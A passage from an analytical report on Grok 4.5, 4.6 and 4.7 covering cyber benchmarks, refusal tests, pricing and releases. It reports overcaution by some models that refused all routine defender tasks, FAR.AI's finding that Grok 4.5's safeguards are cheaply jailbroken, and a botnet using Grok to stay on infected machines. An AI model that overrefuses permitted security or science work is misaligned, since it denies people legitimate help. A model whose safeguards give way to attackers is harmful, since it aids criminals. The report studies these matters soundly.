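Grok 4.5 ranked first in the original card. SpaceXAI explained in a footnote that Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models had refused to reproduce any of the flaws. SpaceXAI had switched off its own safeguards for the test, so the chart did not show whether Grok 4.5 was more capable than Opus 4.8.

A score that mixes refusals with ability can mislead in both directions. If a model refuses 60% of the tasks and solves 80% of the rest, it scores 32%, the same as a model that attempts every task and solves 32% of them. The two pose very different risks, because anyone who gets around the first model's refusals has a tool that works 80% of the time. But a security engineer who wants help today may care only about the 32%.

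For the revision, SpaceXAI took rival models' scores from their developers' documents, using results measured without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%, the figure in Anthropic's system card. SpaceXAI also added GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not made generally available. Grok 4.5 now ranked third of six models.

GPT-5.5's score may also have been too low because OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the tasks. It stayed at 73.7% in the revision, but SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card lists it as 81.8%, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI has not explained the change. Grok 4.5's score also changed, from 80.4% to 79.0%, possibly because SpaceXAI reran the test.

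These differences are too small to support a ranking. If each model attempted every task once, the standard error of a score near 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1507), or about one point. Harness differences probably matter more, since Anthropic once raised Opus 4.6's score by seven points just by adjusting its harness. Although depthfirst was developing its own tests, it makes a sound point that some failures on CyberGym come from mismatches between a flaw's description and its repair, so small gaps near the top are hard to interpret. The results show only that Grok 4.5 was roughly level with the leading models at reproducing known flaws.

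### Finding, repairing and exploiting flaws

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.5's cyber abilities are most useful to defenders, but its own later results give that claim little support. SecureCodeReview is an internal test in which a model has to repair the security problems in a realistic codebase without adding new ones. SpaceXAI reports 49.4% for Grok 4.5, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.5% and GPT-5.5 at 64.1%. On CVE-Bench, where an agent attacks copies of real web applications with known flaws, Grok 4.5 scored 35.2%. That is far below its CyberGym score, though the two tests are too different for a precise comparison.

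The first outside result came one day after the launch, when XBOW, a security company that uses AI models to look for weaknesses, reported running Grok 4.5 on its own benchmark. The model eventually solved about 93% of it. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* puts it slightly ahead of Mythos and GPT-5.5 when each model could take the same number of steps, although those two did better on short runs. With about $1 to spend, Grok 4.5 solved around 75%, compared with about 65% for the nearest alternatives. Above $10 or so, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more.

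On coding tasks, Grok 4.5 cost less than GPT-5.5 partly because it used far fewer tokens. On security work, XBOW found that the two used similar numbers of tokens, so the saving came mostly from Grok 4.5's lower prices.

In half of Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), the agent has to trigger a flaw, and in the other half it has to repair one. The first half is harder than CyberGym in one respect, because the agent gets no description of the flaw. In the results of 5 November, Grok 4.5 scored 71.0% at an average cost of $2.95 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3% at about the same cost, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.6% at $0.40 per task. XBOW had not tested any GPT-5.6 model, so its claim about Grok 4.5's value was soon out of date.

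Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which makes some newer models look weak. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in an entry marked "CVP", presumably one with fewer restrictions on security work. Grok 4.5 scored 71%, so it can't have refused more than 29% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 refused all the similar tasks in SpaceXAI's CyberGym run.

None of these results shows whether Grok 4.5 could carry out a serious attack from beginning to end, because a model can be good at triggering flaws but poor at exploiting them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 75.2% on CyberBench, four points more than Grok 4.5. But in a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed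 to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in about 20. The two bodies switched off the American models' safeguards for the same reason that SpaceXAI revised its chart.

CAISI could run such a test on Grok 4.5. It signed a testing agreement with xAI in May (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), but there is no known public assessment of the model. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark that tests whether an agent can find a flaw, prove it and repair it, across 920 real cases. Neither version of the Grok 4.5 card includes this benchmark.

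### HackerBench and what Grok 4.5 refuses

SpaceXAI measures refusals separately, with a test of its own called HackerBench v0.2. It consists of practice hacking exercises in a closed environment. Some of the requests are ones that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse, and others are harmless. Each model ran with its usual safeguards on:

| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
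|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.5 had the best result on the first measure and tied for the best on the second. SpaceXAI added GPT-5.6 Sol's figures later, in the Grok 4.6 card.

Grok 4.5 had an advantage because SpaceXAI wrote the requests, decided which ones a model should refuse and trained Grok 4.5 to follow its own policy. SpaceXAI labeled the column "harmful compliance" in the first card, then changed this to "harmful/dual-use" in the revision and explained that some requests were borderline. A rival that answers a borderline request may be correctly following a different policy. SpaceXAI has not published the requests or said how many there were.

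The harmless requests must also have been easy to recognize, because Opus 4.8 refused none of them but refused all of CyberGym, which consists of work that defenders do routinely. A zero in the second column therefore doesn't mean a security engineer would never get an unnecessary refusal. There may also have been few harmless requests. GPT-5.5's 1.1% could be one refusal in about 90, and with only 90 requests, Grok 4.5's true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%.

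SpaceXAI has given few details of how the safeguards work. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how the company trained an earlier model to refuse harmful requests. The company first trained it on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests, which teaches a model to tell them apart. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI also mentions an "input decider" for cyber and biology requests, presumably one of its input filters.

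### An outside test of the safeguards

On 29 July, three weeks after the launch, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a much less favorable result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026). FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four models by running the same automated attacks against each. It then estimated how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

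Of the four models FAR.AI tested, Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak, and its safeguards were weakest in cybersecurity. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost little to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over a hundred times as much as it had for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict HackerBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than four times as many of the unwanted requests as Grok 4.5. HackerBench mostly measures which requests each company wants its model to refuse, while FAR.AI tested how well those refusals hold up against someone determined to get around them. FAR.AI's test matters more for serious misuse, since a criminal who gets a refusal is likely to try again. SpaceXAI's low average in its own jailbreak test is also consistent with FAR.AI's result, since the average could be low even if a few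 attacks nearly always work.

The two stronger models withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried, but FAR.AI does not treat this as a guarantee that they would withstand others. It also says that every weakness it found has a known defense that other developers already use. SpaceXAI could therefore have fixed much of the weakness without giving up its promise of full access for legitimate users.

### Full access, fallback or a restricted release

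SpaceXAI promises in the card not to restrict any legitimate use or silently switch users to a weaker model. When Grok 4.5 won't help with a request, it refuses rather than switching models. Anthropic routes certain Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, which it didn't release to the general public.

The best argument for SpaceXAI's policy is that defenders need the same skills as attackers. Someone who maintains a small open-source project may have no security team and no chance of being invited to a restricted program, but can pay $2 per million tokens. The policy also makes results predictable, because a company that tests Grok 4.5 on its own code knows which model produced the answer. However, SpaceXAI usually can't tell who is asking, so it has to rely on the model and its filters to detect bad intentions. FAR.AI found those safeguards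 easy to get around.

Fallback lets Anthropic sell a stronger model to everyone while keeping its most dangerous skills behind a filter. Opus 4.8 answers instead, and its answer will usually be good enough for an innocent question that happens to mention a password. Fallback works less well for real security work. If a request to reproduce a flaw goes from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 may refuse it, as it did throughout SpaceXAI's test. The filter also catches harmless work, and fallback was common even in Artificial Analysis' office tasks.

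A restricted release gives selected defenders time to repair their software before attackers have a model of the same strength. The developer can also check who its customers are instead of guessing their intentions from prompts. But the head start may be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the UK institute found their cyberattack abilities similar. A few weeks can be enough to repair the worst flaws, but that doesn't help organizations without access.

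xAI says in its safety framework that it tracks offensive cyber abilities, but it sets no numerical limit for them. So outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4.5's score of 80.4% on CyberGym was well within what the company would accept or close to the point where it would have held the model back.

### Reported misuse

No known public report connects Grok 4.5 by name with a real cyberattack. The closest case is x47.c, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that runs on Windows machines. The security firm Qrator found it being offered to criminals, according to *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026). In September, *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the botnet's software uses Grok to help it stay on infected computers.

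The reports identify the model only as xAI's Grok, so it could have been Grok 4.5 or another version. Grok only picked from a list of actions that the botnet's makers had written in advance. This takes none of the skill that CyberGym measures, and a much weaker model could probably have done it. A filter may also allow a request to choose from a list if nothing in the request shows what the choice is for.

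## July to December 2026: Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and what became of Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, five weeks after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It trained both with Cursor and kept the basic price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Musk had promised a new model every month for the rest of the year, each trained from scratch. The pace seems to have slowed after September. *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub was still recommending Grok 4.7 as the replacement for older Grok models in mid-November.

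### Grok 4.6: longer training at the same size

SpaceXAI probably built Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 rather than training it from scratch. In the model card, SpaceXAI describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5, in the same 1.5-trillion-parameter family and with the same pretraining cutoff of January 2026. The main changes were in supplemental training, which ran longer and used an improved optimizer, the method that adjusts the parameters. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) also highlights the use of AI-generated data in this stage.

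To train Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI first had Grok 4.5 work through tasks at several effort levels and in several harnesses. It removed bad attempts using model-based checks and trained Grok 4.6 to imitate the rest. It then used reinforcement learning on office work and coding, with new practice environments for web development, computer-aided design and fast GPU code.

SpaceXAI also had an early version of Grok 4.6 try to speed up the software that runs it. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven. Three of them are now used in the Grok chatbot, and together they make it process prompts 3.1% faster and generate text 1.5% faster.

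Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models, Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $0.84 per task. SpaceXAI charged more for cached input than it did with Grok 4.5, at $0.50 per million tokens compared with $0.30 for the older model by then. That difference raises the bill for the earlier hypothetical job, which had 1.5 million cached tokens, from $0.77 to $1.07.

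### Grok 4.7: a larger base and longer tasks

Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model, although the launch announcements don't give its size. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. SpaceXAI also trained the model to work in the harness of Grok Bot, the company's personal agent.

The price per token stayed the same, but Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model produces far more output than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubles the cost per task at the highest effort. SpaceXAI gave up some of the low token use that had been one of Grok 4.5's main advantages in exchange for better results on long jobs.

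### The rebuilt CursorBench

Cursor left its own benchmark out of the Grok 4.5 launch because some of its code had ended up in the training data. Five weeks later, SpaceXAI included the benchmark in the Grok 4.6 card, reporting CursorBench 3.2 scores of 66.7% for Grok 4.5 and 69.9% for Grok 4.6 at high effort. At xhigh, Grok 4.6 scored 70.8%, the best result of any model tested.

That first place deserves some caution because Grok 4.6 could have benefited from the code, even though Cursor had said it would remove it from the data for future models. This could have happened if SpaceXAI continued training from Grok 4.5, which had already learned from the code. SpaceXAI could have left the code out by going back to the base model, but the card doesn't show which model it started from.

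By September, Cursor had moved to CursorBench 4.0, which puts more weight on long coding tasks. Scores were much lower:

| Model and effort | CursorBench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 40.4% |

Fable 5.1 is an update of Anthropic's Fable 5. Grok 4.6 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on the old version of the benchmark but trailed it slightly on the new one. The change could be due to familiarity with the old benchmark, the longer tasks or Grok 4.6's lower effort setting. The two launch announcements for Grok 4.7 don't state whether the new tasks use code that the models have never seen, though Cursor did publish a result in which a competitor won.

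Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* lists a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1, a further version of the benchmark, with an average of 110 steps, 90,268 tokens and $10.19 per task. If the token count covers only output, as it did in the Grok 4.6 card, the output cost $0.54 at $6 per million tokens, and nearly all of the remaining $9.65 would be for input. At the cached price of $0.50 per million tokens, $9.65 would buy about 19 million input tokens, or 175,000 per step. For long tasks like these, the price of cached input matters far more than the price of output.

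### Coding and office work

Several tests have results for all three models:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10.6% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, long office projects (Elo) | 1276 | 1546 | 1657 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 12.9% | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| EEBench, circuit design | 50.9% | 53.0% | 64.0% |

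Grok 4.5's Terminal-Bench and AA-Briefcase scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the other figures come from SpaceXAI's documents. Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort on everything except DeepSWE, while the older models ran at high effort, which exaggerates some of Grok 4.7's gains. On EEBench, Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% at xhigh, so the improvement at equal effort was four points instead of 11.

On DeepSWE 1.1, Grok 4.5 had done much worse in the simple common harness than in Grok Build. Grok 4.6 gained 11 points in the common harness, and training on examples from several harnesses is a likely reason. The further rise to 71.0% is less certain, because with about 450 attempts per model the standard error of the difference is around three points. SpaceXAI's own figures also vary slightly. It reported 53% for Grok 4.5 in that model's card and 54.0% in the Grok 4.6 card. For Grok 4.6, it reported 65.9%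 in the model's card and 65.2% when it launched Grok 4.7.

Grok 4.5 ranked first in July on SWE-Marathon, the set of very long programming jobs, but last of the eight models compared on version 1.1 of the test. Its score barely changed, at 29.4%, while Opus 4.8 rose from 26% to 48.8% and Fable 5 from 24% to 45.0%. Grok 4.6 scored only 31.9%. SpaceXAI doesn't explain what changed in the test, but the July result was poor evidence that Grok 4.5 led at long engineering work.

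At launch, SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 ranked first on Harvey's legal benchmark but gave no score. The claim looks stronger now that SpaceXAI has published, in the Grok 4.6 card, a run by Vals AI that followed Harvey's original method. Grok 4.5 scored 12.9%, ahead of Fable 5 at 11.3% and the newer Opus 5 at 11.7%. All three models failed the great majority of the tasks, so a lawyer would have to check their work closely.

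The card also restores Grok 4.5's DeepSearchQA score to 85.3%, which confirms that the 38.4% in the revised card of 20 July was a mistake. Grok 4.6 scored slightly lower, at 81.6%.

### Fewer dangerous answers, more false ones

SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.6 model card 12 August, so it was ready on launch day, unlike Grok 4.5's. Five days later the company corrected the results of four tests, including MASK and HackerBench. Cursor's page for Grok 4.7 links to a model card, but SpaceXAI's launch announcement doesn't mention one, so the card may have come out later.

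These are the safety results for the first two models:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, SpaceXAI's test | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Self-harm requests handled badly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Jailbreaks from SpaceXAI's collection that worked | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Jailbreaks from StrongREJECT that worked | 1.5% | 3.9% |
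| Biological weapons requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Chemical weapons requests refused | 96.7% | 100% |
| Unwanted hacking requests answered (HackerBench v0.2) | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Security repairs (SecureCodeReview) | 49.4% | 58.7% |

Grok 4.6 refused dangerous requests more reliably but did worse on both tests of truthfulness. The rates are low, so some of the changes could be due to chance. SpaceXAI's hallucination test, unlike the harder AA-Omniscience, can't show whether the later models got better at admitting that they don't know something. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't include FalseClaimBench, on which Grok 4.5 had done very well.

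Jailbreaks from SpaceXAI's own collection almost stopped working, while those from StrongREJECT, a public test, worked more than twice as often. SpaceXAI may have defended the model against the attacks it already knew without making it much more resistant to others, such as the ones FAR.AI had used on Grok 4.5 in July.

For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI replaced the safeguards altogether and said the model resisted jailbreaks better than any other it had tested. Grok 4.7 answered 3.3% of the risky requests on HackerBench v0.3, a newer version of the test. This is less than half the earlier rate, but the two versions may contain different requests. An outside test like FAR.AI's would be stronger evidence.

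SpaceXAI also changed its access policy. With Grok 4.5 it had promised every legitimate user the same model, but security companies can now get Grok 4.7's attack skills by invitation. The new policy is closer to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

### The work on biosafety

The Grok 4.6 card has more biology tests than the Grok 4.5 card. One of them, BioUseBench, contains questions that aren't malicious but whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of the most sensitive ones and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%. SpaceXAI treats the increase as an improvement, although it also means a vaccine researcher with a sensitive question would be refused more often. The company says in the card that it wants to preserve legitimate scientific research.

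Grok 4.6's score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose slightly, from 65.5% to 67.4%, while its score on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. SpaceXAI now says explicitly that the model is below the thresholds in its safety framework, but the model card still gives no number for virology.

Grok 4.7 came first, with 62.4%, on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, a biology software company. SpaceXAI says the model led both at helping with harmless work and at refusing dangerous requests. Measuring both is an improvement on the July card, which gave no rate of mistaken refusals in biology. SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't explain how the 62.4% is calculated or list the competitors' scores.

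### Whether Grok 4.5 is still available

Developers could still use Grok 4.5 through SpaceXAI's API in early December, at the original price of $2 and $6. Artificial Analysis labels the model "deprecated", but this only means the firm measures it every 18 hours instead of every six. In its September release notes, SpaceXAI announced the retirement of an image model but not of Grok 4.5.

GitHub (2026) removed Grok 4.5 from Copilot much sooner, on 19 October, 83 days after adding it, and suggested Grok 4.7 instead. It removed GPT-5.5 the same day and plans to remove Grok 4.6 on 14 December, along with Claude Fable 5 and four other models. Cornelißen points out that GitHub sets its own retirement dates, since Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 2027.

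Grok 4.5 has cheaper cached input than Grok 4.6, and a company that has already tested its software with Grok 4.5 may stay with it to avoid repeating the work. For most new projects, Grok 4.6 is the better choice at nearly the same price.

### Sales, distribution and prices

Large cloud companies quickly began offering the later models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) is dated 19 August, a week after the model's launch, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* gives a release date of 21 August. Google's standard limit was 188,000 input tokens a minute, less than half of one full-length request. Artificial Analysis lists only SpaceXAI as a provider of Grok 4.5. GitHub (2026) added Grok 4.7 on launch day, after taking 20 days to add Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 may have made these companies more willing to offer its successors, but Grok 4.6 was also a stronger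 product.

SpaceX's AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter is poor evidence of Grok 4.5's success, because about half of it was rent paid by Anthropic. The rest includes revenue from the social network X and, from mid-August onward, Cursor's sales. None of these figures shows Grok 4.5's revenue separately, and Cursor is not known to have published the model's share of use in its editor.

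Grok 4.5's effect on competitors' prices is just as uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 17 July that models close to the frontier had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on the Intelligence Index, under a third of GPT-5.5's $0.99. But GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26, though both scored slightly lower. OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to partners in June, so it is unlikely to have developed a cheaper model in response to Grok 4.5.

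OpenAI later cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30, which Artificial Analysis still listed on 12 August, to $4 and $20 by 21 September. Pressure from Grok 4.6 may have contributed, but by then OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which was reason enough to discount the old one.

### Grok 4.7 among the leading models of December

Grok 4.7 is a strong model but no longer among the very best. At launch, SpaceXAI mainly compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra was already out. Astra does appear in some of SpaceXAI's other charts, and in one of them Grok 4.7 beat it at office tasks, with an Elo rating of 1695 to 1542.

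A broader comparison is less favorable to Grok 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index on 27 October, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Grok 4.7 scored no higher if Artificial Analysis included it. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

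Grok 4.6's 61 points in August don't show that it is better than Opus 5.5, because the tests have since changed. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test with two tests of office work and documents. The October version dropped GDPval-AA, one of the tests on which Grok 4.6 did best, and more than half of that version now relies on private questions or answers.

Grok 4.7 also trailed the leaders on some individual tests. It scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 1657 on AA-Briefcase, against 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But it was well ahead on Harvey's legal benchmark, with 19.6% against 6.7% for Fable 5.1.

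Low prices no longer set the Grok models apart as they did in July. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the October index at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 cost. Customers who want most of the best model's ability for much less money now have a good alternative to Grok.
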